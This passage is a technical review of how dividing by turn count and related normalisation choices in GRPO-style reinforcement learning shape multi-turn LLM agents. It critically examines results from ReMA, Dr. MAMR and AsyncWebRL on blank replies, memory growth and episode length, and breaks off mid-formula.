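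Liu and colleagues found the same division outside GRPO, in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging over it is harmless. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, gave much longer wrong answers than correct ones when trained with per-answer averaging. Hard problems could contribute to that gap, since they tend to produce both long answers and mistakes. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer and longer answers without becoming more accurate.

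### Two agents and the blank replies

The best-known claim that 1/T makes agents stop too early comes from *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which divides mathematical reasoning between two agents. A meta-thinking agent plans, checks progress and revises the strategy, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. In the multi-turn version, the agents alternate, and a turn is one message from each. A single model acts as both agents, with different instructions for each. To end the episode, the meta-thinking agent writes a finish tag, and the reasoning agent then gives its last reply. The reward is 1 only if that reply is correct and the meta-thinking agent's last message contains the tag.

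ReMA gives every turn the episode's shared advantage, averages over the tokens within each turn, and then divides the episode's total by its number of turns. Wan and colleagues chose this over averaging all of an episode's tokens together, which would let long turns dominate and might encourage the agents to write excessively long messages. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 800 example conversations. During ReMA training, its accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and its average score on seven test sets rose by about 5%. Training collapsed under other settings for the maximum number of turns and the maximum message length, with the model either repeating itself at length within one turn or producing empty responses after a few turns.

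In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues attributed the empty responses to dividing each episode by its number of turns. They call an agent lazy if it contributes only trivially, and found that ReMA's reasoning agent often left its messages blank, or summarised or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written.

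One of their examples asks for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent noticed that L occurs twice but overlooked the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent gave a blank reply. The meta-thinking agent then ended the episode, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the final answer, when the correct number is 1,260. In an example from their own system, the reasoning agent counted the letters itself, found both repetitions and got the right answer.

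To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message at a time and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the blocked message had little influence. Before training, both agents influenced the conversation substantially. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

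Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. Instructions that forbade blank and trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%, or six more correct answers. The drop to 74.4% may have nothing to do with the number of turns. Zhang and colleagues list seven test scores for ReMA with the 7-billion-parameter model, and four of them, including this one, match to two decimals the scores that Wan and colleagues had published for ReMA's single-turn version. In that version, the meta-thinking agent writes one plan and the reasoning agent writes one solution, so $T$ is always 1.

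### Theorem 1 and the size of the gradient

Zhang and colleagues argue that turn-count division rewards agents for finishing in fewer turns, and that laziness follows because lazy episodes are short. Their Theorem 1 compares two episodes that share the same beginning and earn the same final reward. The short one, $\tau^S$, has $T_S$ turns and the long one, $\tau^L$, has $T_L$. Let $Z_t(\tau)$ be what turn $t$ contributes to the gradient before the division by $T$, and let $g_t(\tau) = Z_t(\tau)/T(\tau)$ be its contribution afterwards. With

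$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert Z_t(\tau^L)\rVert}{\lVert Z_t(\tau^S)\rVert}$$

the theorem is that

$$\text{if } \kappa < \frac{T_L}{T_S}, \text{ then } \frac{\lVert g_t(\tau^S)\rVert}{\lVert g_t(\tau^L)\rVert} > 1$$

The proof, in the paper's Appendix E, is short. It starts from the part of the loss that belongs to a single turn and leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Differentiating what remains gives the advantage times an average over the turn's tokens, all multiplied by $1/T$. Dividing the short episode's contribution by the long one's then gives

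$$\frac{\lVert g_t(\tau^S)\rVert}{\lVert g_t(\tau^L)\rVert} = \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

from which the theorem follows at once. At a turn that the two episodes have in common, the text and the advantage are the same in both, so $\kappa = 1$ and the ratio is exactly $T_L/T_S$. At the turn where they part, $\kappa$ also depends on the two different responses.

The algebra is correct, but it concerns only the size of the contributions. The double bars denote the length of a vector, which is never negative, so the result omits the sign of the advantage. That sign determines whether an update encourages or discourages a response.

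If both episodes succeed, the larger contribution favours the short one, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. When both advantages are negative, a larger contribution is a larger penalty, so the short episode is penalised more. Zhang and colleagues contradict the inequality when they write that the preference for the short episode still holds because "the shorter one is penalized less". Suppose two episodes with the same beginning both fail, after 5 and 20 turns, in a group with a mean of 0.5. A response in their common part gets −0.5/5 = −0.1 from the short failure, four times the −0.5/20 = −0.025 it gets from the long one.

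*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same pattern at the token level, where GRPO divides by answer length. GRPO penalizes shorter negative samples more heavily, so training only on failures encourages longer output, while training only on successes encourages shorter output. Zhang and colleagues say that Dr. GRPO prevents a preference for needlessly long wrong answers. This is the opposite of their claim about turns, even though dividing by answer length and dividing by the number of turns work in the same way.

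The remark is still wrong if we add up each failure's penalty over all of its turns. Dividing by the number of turns gives every failure in a group the same total coefficient, whatever its length. The short failure would have the smaller total only in a loss without 1/T, which is the loss the paper recommends.

With the sign corrected, the theorem supports only the narrower claim that dividing by the number of turns favours the shorter of two successes and the longer of two failures. Its overall effect depends on the mix of outcomes. The corrected claim is also compatible with the opposite complaint, made by Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *AsyncWebRL*, that the same divisor makes web-browsing episodes longer.

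The relative weight of two episodes depends only on the ratio of their lengths, and an episode with four times as many turns usually has roughly four times as many tokens, much as in the earlier pair of ALFWorld episodes. Zhang and colleagues also expect the bias to be much stronger for turns than for tokens because an episode has far fewer turns, but that doesn't follow either.

### How long the lazy episodes were

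Whether 1/T encourages laziness therefore depends on how long lazy successes and lazy failures last. In Appendix F, Zhang and colleagues plot the mean number of turns over the first 20 training steps. Episodes in which an agent left a message blank or trivially copied the other agent were consistently shorter than the rest. The way episodes were classified probably doesn't explain this difference, because if a single blank makes an episode lazy, longer episodes have more chances to contain one, which would make the lazy group longer.

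However, the plot does not separate successes from failures, and the mean length alone cannot determine the direction of the push. Take three kinds of lazy behaviour that all succeed half of the time, in a group with a mean of 0.5:

| Success length | Failure length | Mean length | Push with 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | +0.083 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −0.083 |

All three have the same mean length, but dividing by the number of turns encourages one, discourages another and has no effect on the third. The "ELLIPSE" episode failed after two turns, so the division penalized its blank reply more than it would have in a longer failed episode.

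Dividing by the number of turns could still encourage blank replies when the meta-thinking agent has already written a correct solution. The chance of success is then above the group's mean, so the agents learn to finish quickly, which they can do with a blank reply followed by the finish tag. When the solution is wrong, as in the "ELLIPSE" episode, the chance of success is below the mean, and the same division encourages a longer discussion. The two effects would cancel if the reasoning agent could not tell the situations apart and blanks shortened the episode equally in both. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether blanks were more common after correct solutions.

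The reasoning agent also has no direct control over the number of turns, because the meta-thinking agent decides when to end the episode with the finish tag. In a short successful episode, every message gets the same extra weight, whether it is a blank reply or a careful calculation. The theory therefore explains why blank replies in particular spread only if they make a quick finish more likely in episodes that succeed.

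### Removing the divisor

Zhang and colleagues propose Dr. MAMR, short for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right". It removes 1/T from ReMA's loss without replacing it, which amounts to using a constant divisor of 1. It also adds two signals to the shared advantage, so turns in the same episode can receive different scores.

One signal measures a message's influence on the next message. The code removes the message from the history and compares the probability of the next message with and without it. One comparison may reflect the wording more than the idea, so the method averages over messages with nearly the same meaning from different episodes. A small language model turns each message into a vector, and the code groups messages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. (As printed, the formula subtracts the probability with the message from the probability without it, both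 in logarithms, so it is negative for a message that made the next one more likely. The code presumably reverses the sign.)

The other signal scores restarts, in which the reasoning agent writes a marker to discard its earlier messages and begin again. A restart earns +1 if removing those messages makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the opposite. After normalisation, each signal has a weight of 0.1 in the advantage.

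Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and report the average over seven test sets.

| Model size (parameters) | One agent with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA did worse than a single agent at every model size, while Dr. MAMR did better than a single agent. Training the 7-billion-parameter model was also more stable with Dr. MAMR. ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, but Dr. MAMR's held up, and the influence of both its agents grew. The two methods differ in the divisor, the influence signal and the restart signal, so these comparisons can't show how much the divisor contributed. Some of ReMA's scores also match the earlier single-turn scores, which makes the comparison with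 ReMA even less certain.

The ablation, in which Zhang and colleagues undid one change at a time, is more informative. They ran it with the 7-billion-parameter model on four of the test sets.

| Variant | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With 1/T restored | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without the influence signal | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
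| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

Restoring 1/T lowered all four scores, but two of the test sets are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the fall from 20.00 to 13.33 means the model solved four instead of six. AMC23 has 40, so the fall from 62.50 to 55.00 is a difference of three problems. On Gaokao2023en, which has 385 problems, the difference is six. OlympiadBench has several hundred problems, so its gap of 4.49 points is the best evidence of the four. Even there, two equally good models would typically differ by about 3 points by chance if their mistakes were independent. The paper gives one score per variant and test set, and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs.

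All four gaps are in the same direction, so the divisor plausibly does some harm in this system. But the ablation reports accuracy and not how often the agents left messages blank. It also omits the most direct test, which would remove 1/T from plain ReMA and change nothing else.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the 1/T divisor reduces laziness but doesn't eliminate it. The variant without the influence signal already had the divisor removed, yet it did slightly worse than the variant with the divisor restored on three of the four test sets and no better on the fourth. If the divisor were the main cause of laziness, removing it should have made the influence signal much less important.

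Trivial replies can also appear when the number of turns is fixed. In one single-turn experiment by Wan and colleagues, the meta-thinking agent could break the problem into parts, rewrite it or contribute nothing. The 1-billion-parameter model soon contributed nothing every time, while the 8-billion-parameter model learned to adapt its choice to the problem's difficulty. Wan and colleagues attribute the small model's behaviour to penalties for badly formatted output, which it could avoid most easily by writing nothing.

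Dr. MAMR's loss still divides by length in a way that could matter for blank replies. It averages over the tokens of each turn, so a reply that is little more than an end marker puts the turn's whole weight on that marker, while a 200-token calculation spreads the same weight over 200 tokens. The loss therefore strongly reinforces a blank reply when the episode succeeds and strongly penalises it when the episode fails. Liu and colleagues described the same bias for whole answers, and none of the variants in the ablation removes it within a turn.

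## Longer web-browsing episodes under turn-count division

In the AsyncWebRL paper, Bai and colleagues argue that turn-count division makes web-browsing agents take too many turns and write ever longer notes, which is the opposite of lazy agents finishing early. They also trained pairs of agents whose listed settings differ only in the divisor, a comparison missing from the work on blank replies.

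### Web tasks with a limit on turns

The tasks come from *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project with the same first author. It contains 292,092 training tasks on about 128,000 real websites and 1,167 test tasks on websites that never appear in training. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a list of facts that a correct answer must satisfy. Tasks with one to three facts are easy, those with four to six are medium, and those with seven or more are hard. For example, finding the date of the next Baden Marathon involves one fact, and finding the highest-rated mover in Honolulu on Yelp who takes vehicles and large appliances and offers virtual discussions involves six. GPT-4o also judges the episodes, giving a reward of 1 if an episode satisfies every fact and 0 otherwise.

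AsyncWebRL limits the agent to 10 turns on easy training tasks, 20 on medium ones and 30 on hard ones. An episode that reaches the limit without an answer counts as a failure. Bai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The Instruct version responds directly, and the Thinking version reasons at length first. Each batch has 16 groups of eight episodes, and every group contains at least one success and one failure.

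At each turn, the agent works from the latest screenshot and its own previous response, so to compare two products on different pages, it has to write down the first price before it leaves the first page. The agent is instructed to keep a memory for this, a list of entries each with a name (a key) and a value, such as "Price of product 1" and "10.00". It repeats the memory in every response and, under the prompt's rules, may add entries but not modify old ones, so each new entry makes all later responses longer.

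### From a weaker penalty to longer notes

At the start of training, 30% to 40% of the episodes in a batch succeeded. Successes took 5.1 turns on average and failures 12.5, mostly because the failing agent ran out of turns. From these figures, Bai and colleagues build a chain of four steps:

1. Turn-count division leaves each token of an average failure with 1/12.5 of its penalty, and each token of an average success with 1/5.1 of its credit. The penalty is therefore about 2.4 times weaker, relative to the credit, than it would be with a constant divisor.
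2. Because long failures cost so little per token, the agent drifts toward longer episodes.
3. Each extra turn shows the agent a new page with something to note, so the memory grows with the number of turns.
4. The memory is part of every response, so responses lengthen too, by about a third.

The second step doesn't follow from the factor of 2.4 alone. Suppose every success lasted exactly 5.1 turns and every failure exactly 12.5. Dividing the advantage by length would then leave two values in each group, one for success and one for failure. Any such pair equals the reward times a positive number, minus a constant. The constant is a baseline, which doesn't change the average update, so the agent would still learn in the right direction.

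Turn-count division pushes the agent toward long episodes only if failed episodes on the same task differ in length. When they do, it favours finishing quickly if the agent's chance of success is above the group's mean, and continuing if it is below. An agent with a doubtful answer after four turns would therefore learn to keep browsing, even if browsing did not improve the answer.

Failures outnumbered successes early on, so the pull toward browsing may well have been the stronger of the two. But Bai and colleagues don't report how much failures on the same task differed in length. Their average of 12.5 turns exceeds the limit for easy tasks, so it must include medium and hard ones. Part of the gap between 12.5 and 5.1 probably arises because agents fail harder tasks more often and those tasks allow more turns.

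### Dividing by ten in the code

The proposed correction replaces each episode's turn count with 10, the turn limit for easy tasks. AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, a page of the software's documentation, traces the reward through the code:

1. Each turn becomes its own row, with labels for its episode and group.
2. The code computes one advantage per episode with GRPO's formula, counting each episode once in the group statistics.
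3. It divides the result by the episode's number of turns or, if the developer has set a constant, by that constant.
4. It places this value on the last token of each response, and a running sum from the end of the response copies it to all the other tokens.
5. It clips each token's contribution, corrects for outdated samples and averages over all response tokens in the batch.

The correction changes only the third step, and a developer makes it by setting one field, `step_adv_const_length`, to 10.0, the value that AsyncWebRL's *Configuration* gives for the paper's method. In a group of eight episodes with three successes, the advantage of each token in a 5-turn success then goes from 1.29/5 = +0.258 to 1.29/10 = +0.129, and that of each token in a 12-turn failure goes from −0.77/12 = −0.064 to −0.77/10 = −0.077. A success token now has 1.7 times the weight of a failure token, down from four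 times.

The exact divisor, 10, matters little as long as all episodes share it. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels a constant factor on the advantages because it scales each parameter's change by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. The fifth step averages over all tokens, so the corrected loss is the token mean divided by 10. An episode's weight therefore grows with its number of turns and the length of its responses, and whether long episodes should weigh more is disputed.

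In the code, the uncorrected loss never averages within a turn, so an episode's total weight is proportional to its average number of tokens per turn. An episode with 240 tokens per turn has a third more weight than one with 180, however many turns each has. The documentation instead describes this loss as giving every episode the same total weight. ReMA's loss does average within each turn, so criticisms of 1/T in the two systems apply to slightly different formulas.

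### Same success rate, shorter episodes

For both models, success rates on the test tasks stayed close throughout training, whichever divisor was used. With turn-count division, however, the agents took more turns per episode, and their responses grew to around 240 tokens per turn.

The contents of the memory differed even more. Bai and colleagues compared the keys in the memories of the two Instruct agents:

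| | 1/T | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the same keys at the first and last turn | 7% | 65% |
| Pairs of consecutive turns with the same keys | 36% | 76% |
| Keys with generic names, such as "search_query" | 34% | 11% |

Short episodes offer fewer chances to change a key, so the first row partly reflects the difference in episode length. The second row avoids this problem because it compares single pairs of turns. On the project page, Bai and colleagues report that the memory is roughly a third of its former length with the constant divisor.

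In one episode, an agent trained with 1/T had to find the contact email for vendors at the Crawfordsville Strawberry Festival. Its memory grew from four entries at the first turn to about 50 at the last. A few held email addresses, but many recorded the browsing itself, with keys such as "scroll_action_performed", "contact_link_visible" and "attempted_to_click_on_contact_link_again". The agent copied most of this text from one response to the next with near certainty. The agent's average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, fell from 0.0297 at the first turn to 0.0077 at the last.

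Shorter episodes and responses also save computation. To avoid comparing runs on different hardware, Bai and colleagues compared the last 20 training steps of each run with its first 20.

| Model and divisor | Reduction in gradient-update time | Reduction in total time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 1/T | 3% | 4% |
| Instruct, constant | 15% | 19% |
| Thinking, 1/T | 5% | 5% |
| Thinking, constant | 11% | 18% |

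These figures are stronger evidence that the constant divisor shortens episodes than that 1/T lengthens them. Updates became slightly faster over the course of training with 1/T. They should have become slower if the agents had finished with more turns and longer responses than they started with, unless most of the growth came in the first 20 steps. In an appendix on batch size, Bai and colleagues also list "falling steps per trajectory" among the behaviours they are trying to explain. So the agents trained with 1/T took more turns than those trained with the constant divisor, but not clearly more than they had taken before training.

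For the Instruct model, total time fell to 81% of its starting value with the constant divisor and to 96% with 1/T. These within-run measurements imply a relative speedup of about 1.2-fold, far less than the 1.80-fold speedup per step that the paper's conclusion attributes to the constant divisor.

Each condition also had only one run. Bai and colleagues justify this with a result from the WebGym paper, where they trained the same agent twice and the peak success rates differed from their average of 34.5% by only 0.4 points. That is some evidence that success rates are repeatable, but it comes from a different training method and doesn't show how much memory habits vary between runs. An agent that happens to start adding generic entries early may reinforce the habit for the rest of training, and a second run with the same divisor might develop a different one. The differences in episode and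 response length are more credible, because they appeared in both the Instruct and the Thinking model, whereas keys were compared only for Instruct.

Responses can also lengthen without turn-count division. *OpenWebRL*, a project with some of the same authors, trained agents on WebGym tasks with a loss that leaves out 1/T. Over 80 rounds of training, the average episode fell from 14.0 turns to 8.9 and from about 10,900 tokens to 7,900, but individual responses grew longer. The agents more often summarised what they had done (in 21.4% of turns, up from 14.5%) and diagnosed what was blocking them (23.7%, up from 14.2%), and they wrote more in those turns. The loss averages over the tokens within each turn, which can itself affect response length, and the project has no matching run with 1/T.

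### A new prompt, longer limits and training on successes

To test whether the divisor causes the memory growth, Bai and colleagues ran three further experiments, all with 1/T in the loss. The first replaced the append-only rule with an instruction to compress the memory at every turn. The second doubled the turn limits to 20, 40 and 60. The third used RAFT++, which trains only on successes. They report how many entries the Instruct agent added, deleted and changed per turn for all but the experiment with doubled limits.

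| Training | Prompt | Successes: added / deleted / changed | Failures: added / deleted / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Append | 0.65 / 0.08 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.02 / 0.23 |
| GRPO, 1/T | Append | 1.11 / 0.26 / 0.83 | 1.13 / 0.31 / 1.10 |
| GRPO, 1/T | Compress | 0.84 / 0.28 / 1.14 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 1.46 |
| GRPO, constant | Append | 0.24 / 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.06 / 0.34 |
| RAFT++, 1/T | Append | 0.64 / 0.08 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.06 / 0.43 |

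The proposed chain does not fully explain the second row. Longer episodes explain the longer final memory because they give the agent more turns in which to add entries. But the agent trained with 1/T also added more entries per turn, about 1.1 compared with 0.65 or fewer before training, and extra turns cannot explain that higher rate. If the divisor is the cause, it must also affect note-taking in some way that the chain does not include.

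Bai and colleagues conclude that the compressing prompt failed because its rates remained above those of the untrained model. The prompt looks more effective if we subtract deletions from additions. With the append-only prompt, the memory grew by 0.85 entries per turn in successes and 0.82 in failures. With the compressing prompt, it grew by 0.56 and 0.46, so the growth in successes was about the same as before training (0.57). Only the rate of changed values rose, which is unsurprising because the agent was told to rework its notes at every turn. The prompt therefore removed a good part of the growth, though less than the constant divisor did. In the appendix, Bai and colleagues write more cautiously that the prompt "only mitigates" the effect. No run combines the compressing prompt with the constant divisor.

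With doubled turn limits, the agent accumulated entries even faster, at about one per turn on both easy and medium tasks. Bai and colleagues had predicted this, since longer limits allow longer failures and 1/T weakens the penalty for those failures further. But they did not test doubled limits with the constant divisor, and longer limits may change an agent's habits under any divisor. Turn limits can have a large effect on training even without 1/T. In the WebGym paper, whose training objective omits it, Bai and colleagues shortened the limits from 15, 30 and 45 turns to 10, 20 and 30, and the peak success rate rose from 38.2% to 42.9%. They suggest that tighter limits keep the agent from learning on episodes that succeed only after a lot of unproductive browsing.

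RAFT++ is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the theory. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for mathematics problems. It keeps only the highest-scoring answers to each problem, makes them more probable and clips the changes in probability as PPO does. AsyncWebRL's version trains only on successful episodes and divides each episode's loss by its number of turns. Bai and colleagues report that, in successful episodes on easy tasks, the number of keys in the memory rose almost as fast under RAFT++ as under GRPO with 1/T. They conclude that the divisor is responsible, because it is one of the few things the two methods share.

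Yet RAFT++ does not penalize failures, so dividing by the turn count T cannot weaken a penalty. Among successes, this division favours short episodes. If memory grows because episodes get longer, RAFT++ should therefore have reduced it.

The rates in the table could have another explanation. In successes, the RAFT++ agent added and deleted entries almost exactly as often as the untrained model. In failures, it added entries twice as often as the untrained model, 0.44 per turn instead of 0.22. Bai and colleagues describe the effect on failures as muted, which is true compared with GRPO but not compared with the untrained model. Before training, the model took more notes when it succeeded than when it failed. An agent that learns by copying its successes would take notes at that higher rate in all its episodes, including those that end in failure. This would produce the pattern in the table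 whether or not the loss was divided by the number of turns.

The RAFT++ run also excluded turns that left the screenshot unchanged. The agent has least to write down on those turns, so it learned mainly from turns with something new to note. Running RAFT++ without dividing by T would show whether the division contributes anything.

A similar objection applies to the drop in entropy under 1/T, which Bai and colleagues attribute to repetitive text in the memory. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on correct answers made entropy fall rapidly in mathematics, where the model keeps no such memory. Turn-count division brings GRPO somewhat closer to that kind of training because it shrinks the weight of long failures. It might therefore lower entropy directly, and the lower entropy might then cause the repetitive notes.

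### The gains on harder tasks

The most prominent results in the AsyncWebRL paper are its success rates on the test tasks, where the agent gets 30, 50 or 70 turns depending on difficulty. For the Instruct model, Bai and colleagues report these peak rates, in percent:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| WebGym's method | 50.9 | 24.1 | 4.8 | 42.9 |
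| RAFT++ with 1/T | 46.6 | 27.8 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| GRPO with the constant divisor | 52.4 | 34.3 | 7.1 | 45.4 |

Relative to WebGym's method, the rate rose by 42% on medium tasks and 48% on hard ones, although the gain on hard tasks is only 2.3 percentage points. In its list of contributions, the paper attributes these gains to the new divisor. But unlike the method in the second row, the one in the last row learns from failures as well as successes, compares episodes within groups, collects episodes asynchronously and corrects for outdated samples. When Bai and colleagues changed only the divisor, the overall test reward stayed nearly the same.

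The divisor cannot explain the improvement over WebGym, because WebGym's objective adds up the log-probabilities of all the actions in each successful episode without dividing by the number of turns. RAFT++ adds the 1/T factor that Bai and colleagues criticise elsewhere in the paper, so the RAFT++ row is not the like-for-like reproduction of WebGym's method that they present it as. They attribute its 3.6-point shortfall to correcting for outdated samples, but the 1/T factor is another difference between the two methods.

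## Counting one outcome once per turn

A divisor changes the weight of an advantage the code has already computed. Episode length can also change the advantage itself if the code averages rewards over rows, because that average counts a long episode's outcome more times than a short one's.

### From rows to a group mean

Averaging over rows gives the same result as averaging over episodes when each episode is one written answer, but the results differ when each turn has its own row, unless the code checks which rows belong to the same episode. *Add trajectory-level deduplication for GRPO advantage normalization* (zzjweb, 2026), a proposed change to Microsoft's training library Agent Lightning, traces the problem to code inherited from Verl. That code adds each row's reward to a list for its task, then computes the list's mean and standard deviation. A 50-turn failure therefore adds fifty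 zeros to the list, and a 14-turn success adds fourteen ones.

Suppose a group has $G$ episodes, and episode $i$ produces $n_i$ rows and has outcome $y_i$. The turn-weighted and episode-weighted means are

$$\mu_{\text{turn}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i y_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \mu_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i y_i$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $G$ turns it into $\mathbb{E}[ny]/\mathbb{E}[n]$, where each average counts every episode once. The covariance of $n$ and $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[ny] - \mathbb{E}[n]\,\mathbb{E}[y]$, and so

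$$\mu_{\text{turn}} - \mu_{\text{ep}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[ny] - \mathbb{E}[n]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbb{E}[n]} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, y)}{\mathbb{E}[n]}$$

Zhang and colleagues give this identity in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, which is also the source of the earlier ALFWorld pair. In that pair, the success has 14 rows and the failure has 50. The average number of rows is 32, the average outcome is 0.5 and the average of their product is 7. The covariance is 7 − 16 = −9, so the mean falls by 9/32, from 0.5 to 0.219. Counting rows directly gives the same answer, since 14 of the 64 rows contain a 1.

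Differences in episode length change the mean only when length correlates with outcome. If successes and failures have the same average length, the turn-weighted mean equals the episode-weighted mean, even if individual episodes range from five turns to fifty. The turn-weighted mean is lower if failures run longer on average and higher if successes do.

The turn-weighted mean also depends on how a developer stores the data. If the code discarded every turn to which ALFWorld replied "Nothing happens", long failures would probably lose more turns than successes, and the group's mean would rise even though no outcome had changed.

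### The square root of the length ratio

In the ALFWorld pair, counting each episode once gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. Counting each turn once gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.219 \times 0.781} \approx 0.413$, so the successful episode's advantage is 0.781/0.413 ≈ +1.89 and the failed episode's is −0.219/0.413 ≈ −0.53.

An appendix of *When Credit Turns Against Tools* derives the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the share of entries in the list that are successes. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the two advantages are

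$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If each episode counts once, $p$ equals the success rate $q$. If each turn counts once, failures gain entries in proportion to their length. With $\Delta$ as the average number of turns in a failure divided by the average number in a success,

$$\frac{1-p}{p} = \Delta\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Substituting this into the advantages multiplies a success's advantage by $\sqrt{\Delta}$ and divides a failure's by $\sqrt{\Delta}$. For the ALFWorld pair, $\Delta = 50/14 = 3.57$ and $\sqrt{\Delta} = 1.89$. The table also includes the earlier group with three successes in eight, assuming every success lasts 14 turns and every failure lasts 50.

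| Group | How outcomes count | Mean | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success, one failure | Once per episode | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Once per turn | 0.219 | +1.89 | −0.53 |
| Three successes, five failures | Once per episode | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| | Once per turn | 0.144 | +2.44 | −0.41 |

These figures use the population standard deviation. The code in zzjweb's proposal uses the sample standard deviation, which would make the pair's advantages ±0.71 with two entries, and +1.88 and −0.53 with 64 entries.

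Few tasks have a length ratio as large as the ALFWorld pair's. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, WebShop failures averaged 5.29 turns and successes 4.81, which gives a factor of only 1.05. For Qwen2.5-3B on math problems with a Python tool, failures averaged 3.15 turns and successes 2.38, which gives a factor of 1.15.

The ratio can also change during training. In one run with the same model, correct and incorrect episodes both averaged about 2.13 turns over the first 200 steps, so the two ways of counting would have given nearly the same mean. Over the next 300 steps, incorrect episodes averaged 3.03 turns and correct ones 2.16. The episode-weighted mean was then 0.252 and the turn-weighted mean 0.198. These figures pool all the tasks in a batch, but the advantage compares only attempts at the same task. If harder tasks take more turns, the gap within a typical group may be smaller.

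### What adds up to zero

Episode-weighted advantages add up to zero over episodes. Turn-weighted advantages instead add up to zero over turns:

$$\sum_i n_i A_i = 0$$

In the group of eight, the three successes have 42 turns in total and the five failures have 250. With the turn-weighted mean, credit and penalties cancel across turns, because 42 × 2.44 and 250 × 0.41 both come to about 102. Counted once per episode, they leave a surplus of 3 × 2.44 − 5 × 0.41 ≈ +5.3. With the episode-weighted mean, credit and penalties cancel across episodes, but the sum over turns is about −139.

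Whether the coefficients in the loss cancel therefore depends on both the mean and the averaging rule. The row mean matches the turn-weighted mean because both weight every turn equally, and dividing by turn count matches the episode-weighted mean because both weight every episode equally. If a developer combines the row mean with episode-weighted advantages and failed episodes run longer, most of the total weight is negative, and training on the batch lowers the probability of much of what the model wrote.

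For a loss that sums over turns, this surplus of penalties, like any common push, cancels on average over many batches, but it can still make individual updates noisier. This may partly explain why success on ALFWorld fell when Zhang and colleagues corrected only the group statistics and kept a loss that averages over tokens.

Under turn-count division, changing the mean can also change the average update. With the episode-weighted mean of 3/8, the division raised the toy agent's push toward searching from 3/48 to 4/48. The turn-weighted mean is higher, at 1/2, because the agent's successes last longer than its failures, and using it raises the push to 5/48.

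### A baseline weighted by length

zzjweb describes counting every turn as a source of bias. But if the loss sums over turns, any fixed baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, and in a large group the turn-weighted mean is nearly fixed for a given task. The advantages of +2.44 and −0.41 then produce an average update in the same direction as +1.29 and −0.77. The update is 1.38 times as large, because the gap between success and failure is 2.85 instead of 2.07.

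That factor varies between tasks. If seven of eight episodes succeeded and the lengths stayed the same, turn weighting would shrink the update to 0.70 times its episode-weighted size. So when failures take more turns than successes, counting turns moves weight from tasks the agent usually solves to tasks it usually fails.

A baseline also affects the variance of the update, and the plain average reward does not generally minimise it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a whole episode, which is the sum of its turns' contributions $u_h$. Since the baseline does not change the average update, minimising the variance means minimising $\mathbb{E}[\lVert g\rVert^2 (R-b)^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

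$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lVert g\rVert^2 R]}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert g\rVert^2]}$$

This is an average reward that gives more weight to episodes with large gradients. It equals the plain mean if reward is uncorrelated with the squared gradient norm, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which credits the formula to Weaver and Tao (2001). The covariance identity for row counts has the same form, with $n$ in place of $\lVert g\rVert^2$.

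Computing a separate gradient for every episode would be expensive. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, replace its squared size with the length of the answer. Their method, OPO, uses the baseline

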